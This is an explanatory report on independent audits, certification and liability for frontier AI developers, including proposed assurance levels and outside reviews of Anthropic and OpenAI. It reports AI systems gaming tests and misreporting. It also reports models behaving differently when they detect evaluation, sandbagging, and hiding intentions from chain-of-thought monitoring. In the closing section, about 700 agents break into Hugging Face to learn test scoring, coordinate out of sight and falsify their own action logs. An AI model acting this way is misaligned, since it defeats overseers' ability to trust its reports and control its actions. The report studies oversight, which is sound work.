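# Independent Audits, Certification and Liability for Developers of Advanced AI

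## What has been demanded, by whom, and in what terms

Independent audits, certification and legal liability are proposed ways of holding the companies that build the most capable AI systems accountable to outsiders. An auditor checks how a company works, a certificate shows that it passed, and liability law makes it pay when its product injures someone. Other industries have had such checks for decades. For AI, the demand reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its more than 31,000 signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

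The pause that "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for never happened, but two of the open letter's other requests have lasted longer. The signatories wanted the labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, "rigorously audited and overseen by independent outside experts", that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also asked policymakers for "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem" and "liability for AI-caused harm". They did not specify who would choose the auditors, what standards the auditors would apply, or whether a developer that had taken care would still be liable. They noted that OpenAI had itself written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had arrived.

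Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) filled in some of the gaps. Auditing is the first of its seven recommendations and liability the fourth. The institute now wanted developers to be required to obtain certification from accredited auditors before deployment. The duty would cover general-purpose models, models that took large amounts of computing power to train, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. To be certified, a developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclose any risk that remained. The institute based the proposal on the European Union's draft AI Act, which already required "conformity assessments" for high-risk systems. It contrasted the Act with the voluntary American framework, under which a company could "accept" a risk that would fall on other people.

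The paper went much further than the letter on liability. Developers of general-purpose AI would be strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. If a developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised a business to deploy its system, the two would share "joint and several" liability. An injured person could then collect the full sum from either company, leaving the companies to settle the split.

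The next prominent version came from scientists. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 authors that *Science* published in May 2024, asked for more access for auditors than the earlier version had, and less liability for developers. It argued that regulators should require developers to let external auditors work on site from the start of a model's development, inspect its inner workings, and train it further to see what abilities emerge. Developers would have to prove that their plans kept risk within acceptable limits. They would owe damages only for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, but these would include the foreseeable harms of deploying a powerful system whose behaviour they could not predict.

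By 2026 the companies were making such demands too. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, he compared AI models to aircraft and called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party, with government power to block a model that failed. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and a voluntary White House accord then urged the rest of the industry to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he listed testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. Because a single company's defection could put the public at risk, he wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution"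 (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and allied groups (2026), including the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders in September that auditing must be "both mandatory and conducted independently".

Liability has dropped out of these demands. It is not one of Amodei's five principles, and the campaigners did not ask for it in their letter to the Senate. Anthropic's companion page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes civil penalties tied to a company's global revenue, but these would go to the state for a broken rule and would not compensate anyone. The companies may prefer audits to lawsuits because they can budget for the cost of an audit, but that would not explain why the campaigners left liability out. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees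 of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not request auditing or liability.

### Who has objected

Amodei has given the best statement of the case against early rules. He wrote in the June essay that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated industry, and that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Laws written then might have produced pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed only transparency laws at first. Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then.

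This argument holds only until a certain date, which Amodei now believes has passed. It is also a stronger argument against auditing than against liability, because an auditor needs criteria in advance, while a court can deal with a kind of accident that no regulator had thought of.

A different complaint is that the companies asking for rules would profit from them. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it governs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of this suspicion but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself at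 all.

The charge of regulatory capture is a stronger argument against letting a leading company draft the criteria than against having someone check whether developers meet them. Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small firms, but Anthropic's proposal would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, which would exempt most potential challengers.

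The trade group CCIA wants a single federal rulebook in place of separate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), while ARI and its allies want a federal minimum that states may exceed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation more generally, as Stanton noted, and congressional Republicans have mostly followed.

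Some people who want more accountability also object. In 2023, when witnesses at a Senate hearing proposed licences for AI developers, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Verge (*The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*) that she expected a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies would say they had their licence and carry on without facing "any real liability when these systems go wrong". Her worry looks better founded now that the most prominent proposals no longer include liability.

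### What the words mean

People on all sides use "audit", "evaluation" and "certification" loosely, and the example of company accounts helps distinguish them. A company writes its own accounts. Its lenders and shareholders cannot inspect its records themselves, so an outside accounting firm does it for them. The firm reads the records, counts some of the stock, and signs a statement on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules.

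The whole exercise is an audit: a systematic, evidence-based examination of a company's systems and practices, which either confirms its claims or its compliance with set criteria, or fails to. Counting the stock corresponds to an evaluation, a test that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluation might show that a model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen. It would reveal nothing about whether the developer could stop a thief from copying the model, which is why a stack of test results does not add up to an audit. (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by researchers from more than twenty organisations, use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation running it.)

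The accounting firm is a third party, an assessor that is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result. A hospital that tests a model before buying it is not a third party, even if its work is excellent, because it is a customer. The signed statement corresponds to certification, in which an assessor formally declares that a product, system or organisation meets a named standard. Because anybody could issue certificates, a higher body has to approve the issuers. That approval is called accreditation, or licensing when a government requires it.

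The comparison with finance also shows the limits of audits. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in which much of the public believes that audited accounts are free of fraud, while auditors see their job as more limited. The gap could easily be wider for AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that failed a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. A developer can also change its model after the audit, whereas last year's accounts stay the same. Brundage and colleagues think that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks.

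The value of an audit also depends on its criteria, because a developer that wrote its own could pass however weak they were. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) therefore separates whether a developer follows its published safety framework from whether that framework is good enough. ARI would eventually let private organisations help check compliance, but would always leave the judgement of adequacy to the government.

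The legal terms concern who pays after harm occurs. Negligence makes someone liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes them liable whether or not they took reasonable care. Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for harm the defect causes.

If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers and the law lets the hospital sue the developer, what the hospital must prove depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, it must show that the developer was careless, say by skipping a security test that any sensible company would have run. Under strict liability, it must show that the model caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. This difference matters a great deal if nobody outside the company can find out how careful it was. In a product liability claim, the hospital must show that the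 model was defective. The Future of Life Institute chose strict liability for general-purpose AI, while Bengio and colleagues stayed closer to negligence by referring to foreseeable and preventable harm.

### The two problems behind the demands

The information problem is that a frontier developer knows which tests it ran, which it dropped, and who overruled whom before a release, while its customers and regulators mostly know what it chose to publish. Publishing more would help only up to a point, because some details would be useful to attackers or competitors and many take an expert to interpret. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in 2025 had the same access to models as ordinary users.

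The ignorance also has an economic effect, called adverse selection. Suppose two developers publish the same safety promises, but one spends $100 million a year keeping them and the other spends nothing. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay both the same price, so the careful company makes $100 million less profit each year. In time it cuts its safety spending or loses business to the other.

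An audit addresses this directly by sending someone to inspect the developer. But most buyers will never read an audit report, and the developer may have good reasons to keep parts of it confidential. Certification condenses the findings into a signal that a hospital, an insurer or a government purchasing office can use without seeing the evidence. The careful developer can then win business with its $100 million. The signal works only if the certificate is much harder for a careless company to get than for a careful one. If both can pass by filling in the same forms, buyers still can't tell them apart and are falsely reassured.

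The other difficulty would remain even if everyone had full information. A developer collects the revenue from a release, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who never bought anything from it. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. It saves society $100 million on average, but a developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage saves itself just $10 million, so on financial grounds alone it will skip the precaution. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* described "intense competitive pressure" of this kind on both companies and countries.

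Liability addresses this problem by making the developer pay for the damage. In the example, the precaution becomes worth buying once the company expects to pay more than a fifth of the damage. Officials do not have to know in advance which precaution is right, because the company, which knows most about its own system, now has a reason to look for it. An audit does not change this calculation by itself. A developer could agree with all of an auditor's criticism and still find it cheaper to do nothing, unless a regulator, a customer or a court would penalize it for that.

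Liability applies after the harm, and a victim suing for negligence then faces the information problem. This is a good reason to want audits as well as liability. Bengio and colleagues combined the two in one procedure. The developer sets out a "safety case", a structured argument with claims that evidence could prove false. Auditors help the government assess it, and the developer is liable if the claims later turn out to be untrue. This gives the developer a motive to be honest with its auditor. The audit may also help the developer in court, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a credible audit provides evidence of reasonable care.

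## What an audit of an AI developer examines

An audit's value as evidence of a developer's care depends on what the auditor examined and how thoroughly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) offers the most detailed plan for deciding both. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who that same month launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits (Fortune, 2026). Several of his co-authors work for organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical difficulties better than most people, but they would also get more work if companies adopted the plan.

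Under the plan, auditors cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse means people using a model to do harm, from fraud to biological weapons. Unintended system behaviour means a model doing damage nobody asked for, such as permanently deleting important files, and includes humans losing control of a system. Information security covers theft of, and tampering with, assets such as customers' data or the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from how people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. In each category, auditors assess the company against its own claims and policies, the law, and good industry practice.

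The list includes only harms that an investigator could trace to something a company did or failed to do. It leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI. When checked against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of AI failures, the list covered every entry that involved both a frontier system and significant harm. Nothing obvious seems to be missing, but the check is weaker for secret thefts and for disasters that have not happened yet, since neither would be in a public log. California's and New York's laws for frontier developers leave out the social category, so an auditor who checked only compliance with those laws would have no reason to look into emotional dependence.

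### Why the auditor should look beyond the model

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block help with biological weapons in every product. An auditor attacks the company's chatbot for a month, and the safeguards hold. If the auditor then concluded that the claim is true, Brundage and colleagues would call this an "abstraction error", because the auditor has treated one part of the company as the whole. They describe four ways to make this mistake.

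An auditor may test the wrong system, because a developer runs many at once, including older versions of a model, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If a pharmaceutical company has a version without the biology filter, an auditor who spends a month testing only the public chatbot will not find it.

The settings may also change after an audit. A model's behaviour depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it, and on the rules that decide which model answers which user. For example, an engineer might loosen a filter a week after the audit because it frustrates too many biology students. The product would then be less safe, even though the model is the same one the auditor tested.

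Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request might answer pieces of it in separate conversations, or an agent might chain many steps that each look harmless. Testing a model without its controls could also make a careful company look reckless, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk when the controls are strong.

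Finally, a company may protect its chatbot with good login checks and abuse monitoring but leave the servers that store the model's weights comparatively exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filter. The company's claim would still be literally true, because the stolen copy is not one of its products. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and there are probably more cases that are not public.

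One proposal is for auditors to examine the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and the company's governance together. Hardware matters partly because records of computing use can reveal a training run or an internal system that the developer did not mention. Governance covers who may approve a release, who can overrule them, and what incentives the people writing the safety documents had. Examining it helps the auditor decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence.

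An accident in July 2026 supports this view. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model, and this problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing doesn't depend on that.

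### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to a system and sees the outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the activations (the internal values a model computes as it works) and train the model further. Gray-box access lies in between and might include some activations but not the weights. People use these terms loosely. For example, Brundage and colleagues classify the model's raw scores for each possible next word as black-box access in one place and as a deeper form of access in another.

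The best-known argument for giving auditors deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. Auditors who can only query a model have to guess which inputs will make it fail. With white-box access, which includes the model's weights, they can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, look for signs of knowledge that it isn't displaying, and train it a little further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. In the biological weapons case, this last test would show how much protection remains if a customer can retrain the model or a thief takes it. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, data, documentation and internal test results behind a system. In response to concerns about theft, they said auditors could run white-box tests remotely, without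 holding a copy of the weights.

Methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect, so white-box access does not guarantee an answer. But an auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test, and the main objections to granting it are cost and security.

The argument has become stronger since 2024, because models can behave differently when someone is testing them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, *Scientific American*, September 2026) describes an experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. When it believed the person worked at an AI lab, it usually answered more carefully, and it reasoned at greater length and more critically. The effects were small on average. A greater concern for auditors is that older models sometimes wrote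 in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor who only reads a model's output might miss the change in behaviour.

Others think the debate focuses too much on the model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors most need access to people. Practice has moved in this direction. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like an employee's. This differs from white-box access, since many employees can attend meetings and read internal messages without permission to access the model's weights. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges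 that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues want every report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The last column gives Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness |
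|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | There are no glaring problems in the system tested | Achievable now |
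| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of training logs and data; computing records; safety cases; records of incidents and decisions | Repeats of some company tests; long, targeted attacks; checks for deliberate underperformance; interviews across departments | The company did what it said in the areas sampled | Early to mid-2026, with investment in secrecy protocols and standard methods |
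| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; detailed computing records; any system, process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | The company has no major undisclosed training runs and is very unlikely to be hiding a serious problem | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Hardware checks, including taking samples apart; attacks on the monitoring itself; rewards for whistleblowers | The company has kept its commitments even if it was trying to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

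"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might be defined as those whose systems were within three months of the best available at some point in the past year. The AAL-1 minimum is in some tension with the paper's main advice to audit the whole company, since by the paper's own account an AAL-1 auditor learns rather little about anything except the one system under test.

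To see what the levels mean in practice, take the claim about biological weapons again.

At AAL-1, the auditor would spend perhaps three weeks trying to get dangerous help from the chatbot, using a private set of questions about pathogens, and would read a description of its safeguards. If the chatbot gave no dangerous answers, the auditor could report finding no reliable way to get such help in that time. The auditor would have only the company's word that this holds for "every product", and would also have to trust that customers get the same filter settings as the test copy.

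An AAL-2 audit would take months and cover a sample of the products. The auditor would read the unredacted safety case, test what the model can do without its safeguards, and repeat some of the company's own tests. A statistical signature of the model's behaviour would help confirm that customers were using the audited model. Interviews and release records might reveal that a sales team had switched off the filter for the pharmaceutical customer without the approval that company policy requires. If the auditor found nothing like that, the claim would stand for the sampled products. The auditor would still be assuming that the other products were similar, that the company's list of them was complete, and that nobody was trying to deceive.

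Only at AAL-3 could an auditor properly test a claim about all of a developer's models. Computing records would show whether a large unlisted model existed. Automated monitoring would raise an alarm if somebody loosened a filter, and the certificate would lapse until the auditor had investigated. Anyone relying on the certificate would still have to trust the monitoring equipment and the hardware supply chain, and trust that at least one auditor was honest and competent.

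AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company might cheat and had the resources to do it well. They would look for forged logs, altered chips and hidden copies of the model with the filter removed. They could not rule out a trick that the inspection system's designers had not thought of, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

Even then, the word "block" would be a problem. A higher assurance level makes it less likely that the auditor looked in the wrong place or was deceived. It does much less to address the problem Bengio and colleagues raised, that tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability. The company would do better to claim something measurable that an AAL-2 auditor could check, such as how many hours of expert attack its filter had withstood.

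### Whether anyone reached AAL-2 in 2026

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become possible by mid-2026, but no assessment published that year seems to carry the label. AVERI was considering pilots, though Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute was not trying to be the auditor itself.

The closest candidate for an AAL-2 audit is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic supplied a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data. AAL-2 requires that sort of access, or perhaps less. But METR mainly asked how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, while an AAL-2 audit should cover company practices more broadly. The work may also have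 been too quick, since METR published on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the employee-like access, and AAL-2 calls for months.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader in one respect, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment window was one month, and the report covered only risks from AI agents that the companies use themselves.

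### From contract to expiry

The audits Brundage and colleagues propose begin with a contract that sets the scope, objectives and assurance level. The auditor writes down in advance which questions the tests will answer, how to measure the results, and what would count as a pass. This prevents anyone from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the data. The auditor should choose the methods and be free to widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up, because a narrow scope can let a company technically keep its promises while leaving the worst risks unexamined.

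The two sides then agree on what the auditor may examine, how to store it, and who mediates if the company thinks a request goes too far. If the company refuses a request without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as in financial auditing. This means treating the refusal as a bad sign and reporting accordingly. Without such a rule, a company could do better by hiding a weak safeguard than by showing it.

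Auditors gather evidence by testing systems, reading records and interviewing staff. Much of the work is making sure the tests measure the right thing. A model's score on a virology quiz may not show much about whether a novice could make a virus with its help, and a model may do badly on purpose if it can detect that a good score would trigger restrictions. The company should promise not to look at, keep or train on the test questions. The auditor can plant distinctive marker text among the questions to find out later whether the company broke that promise. The auditor also records each procedure in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat it.

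The company receives the draft findings and can correct errors of fact, supply missing context and respond to the conclusions. This is fair, but it is also when the company can most easily pressure the auditors. The plan therefore lets the company comment only at set points, records its objections, and sends unresolved disputes to something like arbitration. Brundage and colleagues count METR's (2025) review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. It is hard to judge whether such revisions improve or soften an audit unless readers can see what changed.

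The final report states the audit's scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommended fixes. The board and senior executives receive the full report, as do regulators in some cases. The public receives a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

Audit findings become outdated as the developer and its systems change. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and to become invalid when one of them changes materially. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough, but a new release, a major training run or a serious incident should prompt a new review. The behaviour of a live product needs continuous automated monitoring. Financial auditors have thresholds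 for which errors are material, but nobody has yet agreed how large a change in an AI system should invalidate a certificate. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse every week, and if it is too high, they will remain valid after the product has become substantially different from the one audited.

### Protecting secrets

Companies' main objection is that every auditor is another way for secrets to leak. A leading model's weights and training methods are worth stealing, and an auditor who works for several rivals could carry ideas between them, even unintentionally.

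Other industries protect confidential information with ordinary precautions. A company considering buying another often sends a "clean team", whose members may read the confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, with different people seeing different parts. They would also sign nondisclosure agreements and be liable for leaks. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only some of its own staff may see.

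Secure enclaves are protected areas of a chip in which an auditor can run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. According to Brundage and colleagues, the software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The tests need protection as well as the model, because a developer that saw the questions could prepare its model for them and because, in biology, the answer key may itself be dangerous.

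These precautions make leaks less likely and are a good reply to the claim that deep access is impossible, but they don't determine how much the public may learn afterwards. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's October assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. The redactions don't lower METR's own confidence in its conclusions, but readers have to take much more on trust.

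Some of the evidence could help an attacker or a competitor, so Chiodo's claim to Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety" seems too strong. Amodei has also said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, raises a more practical worry. She expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Letting the auditor judge the redactions is a partial check. METR (2026) did this for a later Anthropic sabotage report, reading the original and assessing the company's cuts against four criteria. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes over cuts.

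### Cost and the missing upper levels

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit around $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, which is hard to call prohibitive, but a small developer near the frontier could find even an AAL-1 audit expensive.

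The estimates may well be too low. Anthropic announced in September that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, in building capacity for embedded evaluation. That money would build up a whole field rather than pay for one audit, but it is far more than several million a year. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, which would make qualified people harder to find than money.

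The most serious objection is that nobody can yet perform the audits that would catch a determined cheat. An AAL-3 auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, yet someone could disable a safety feature with a simple change or carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, might eventually help, but they still take too much computing power to use on frontier systems. The dates of early and late 2027 assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026. AAL-3 also calls for an engagement lasting several years, so an evaluator who moved in during October 2026 could not have completed one by early 2027 in any case.

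Embedding evaluators inside AI developers could close some of the gap without new technology. US regulators already station inspectors inside nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions. But Edwards described the approach to Krywko as "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who work and socialise with a developer's staff may find it harder to criticise them.

How much the missing levels matter depends on what the audit is for. A hospital choosing between two models mostly needs to know that the developer isn't careless, and AAL-2 would provide much of that assurance. Checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China would probably require AAL-4. Amodei's September proposal is closer to the second case, because he wants embedded evaluators to verify that companies are slowing down. The evaluators would have to rule out a hidden training run, which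 Brundage and colleagues say an AAL-2 auditor cannot do.

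## What outside reviews of AI developers have found so far

In most published reviews, an outside reviewer checks whether a developer's own account of its risks is convincing. Nobody has yet asked an outside reviewer to rule out a hidden training run. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR describes what it saw, how much time it had and what it could not confirm.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

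Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, such as corrupting safety research in a way that later led to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which took ten weeks, agreed that the risk was very low. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and samples of test data, and asked staff further questions.

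The most useful result came from a follow-up question. Much of Anthropic's argument depended on reading the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down bad intentions, the model may just learn to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic found the evidence itself, so this looks more like an oversight than a cover-up, but the error might have gone unnoticed if nobody had asked.

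Anthropic also addressed many of METR's other criticisms. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates were part of the evidence that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap. METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's written answers, but it had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. A developer that wanted to deceive METR could probably still have done so.

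METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, took three weeks. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but raised two major objections. Anthropic had tested the model for bad goals mostly in artificial scenarios, which METR expected it could recognise as tests. Anthropic's main evidence that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous was a survey of 16 employees. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model could not have hidden bad goals from the company's assessment. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, against five for the previous model, although the two sets were not strictly comparable.

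METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it only exists after a release, so the same review done beforehand would have had to reach a weaker conclusion.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the same survey, which Anthropic also used to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three of the 16 employees first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five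 had never directly answered the question. The survey was also poorly worded. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so the risk could still have been substantial even if all 16 employees had chosen it.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the company's conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research in months of public use. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey.

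Anthropic could veto the publication of either of these 2026 reviews, but it let METR say publicly that they were under way, so it could not easily have suppressed one. It had the same veto over a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes recorded no redactions or changed conclusions.

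### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR had much deeper access for its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, doing roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. The work began two months before Anthropic announced the employee-like access and lasted eleven weeks, roughly what the second assurance level calls for. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

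METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported the doubling, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, from an index of model capabilities, was 1.9, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

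The companion review led to a disagreement about Anthropic's own rules. METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside view is useful here because a developer has an obvious interest in deciding that it has not yet reached its own threshold. But readers cannot fully judge who is right because Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment of research speed.

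### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the data turned out to have gaps. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

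OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a conference. The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used it, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They also established that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted that figure with earlier accounts of one or two agents. The investigators judged from the agents' written reasoning that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored, and stealing the answers seems to have mattered less.

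They also checked whether OpenAI had given them a complete record. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Auditors in any industry would recognise this sampling method, which is better than relying on the company's assurance.

Other parts of the evidence were harder to check. Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not run the internal research model behind most of the activity, and they had to request data from OpenAI because they had no direct access to its systems.

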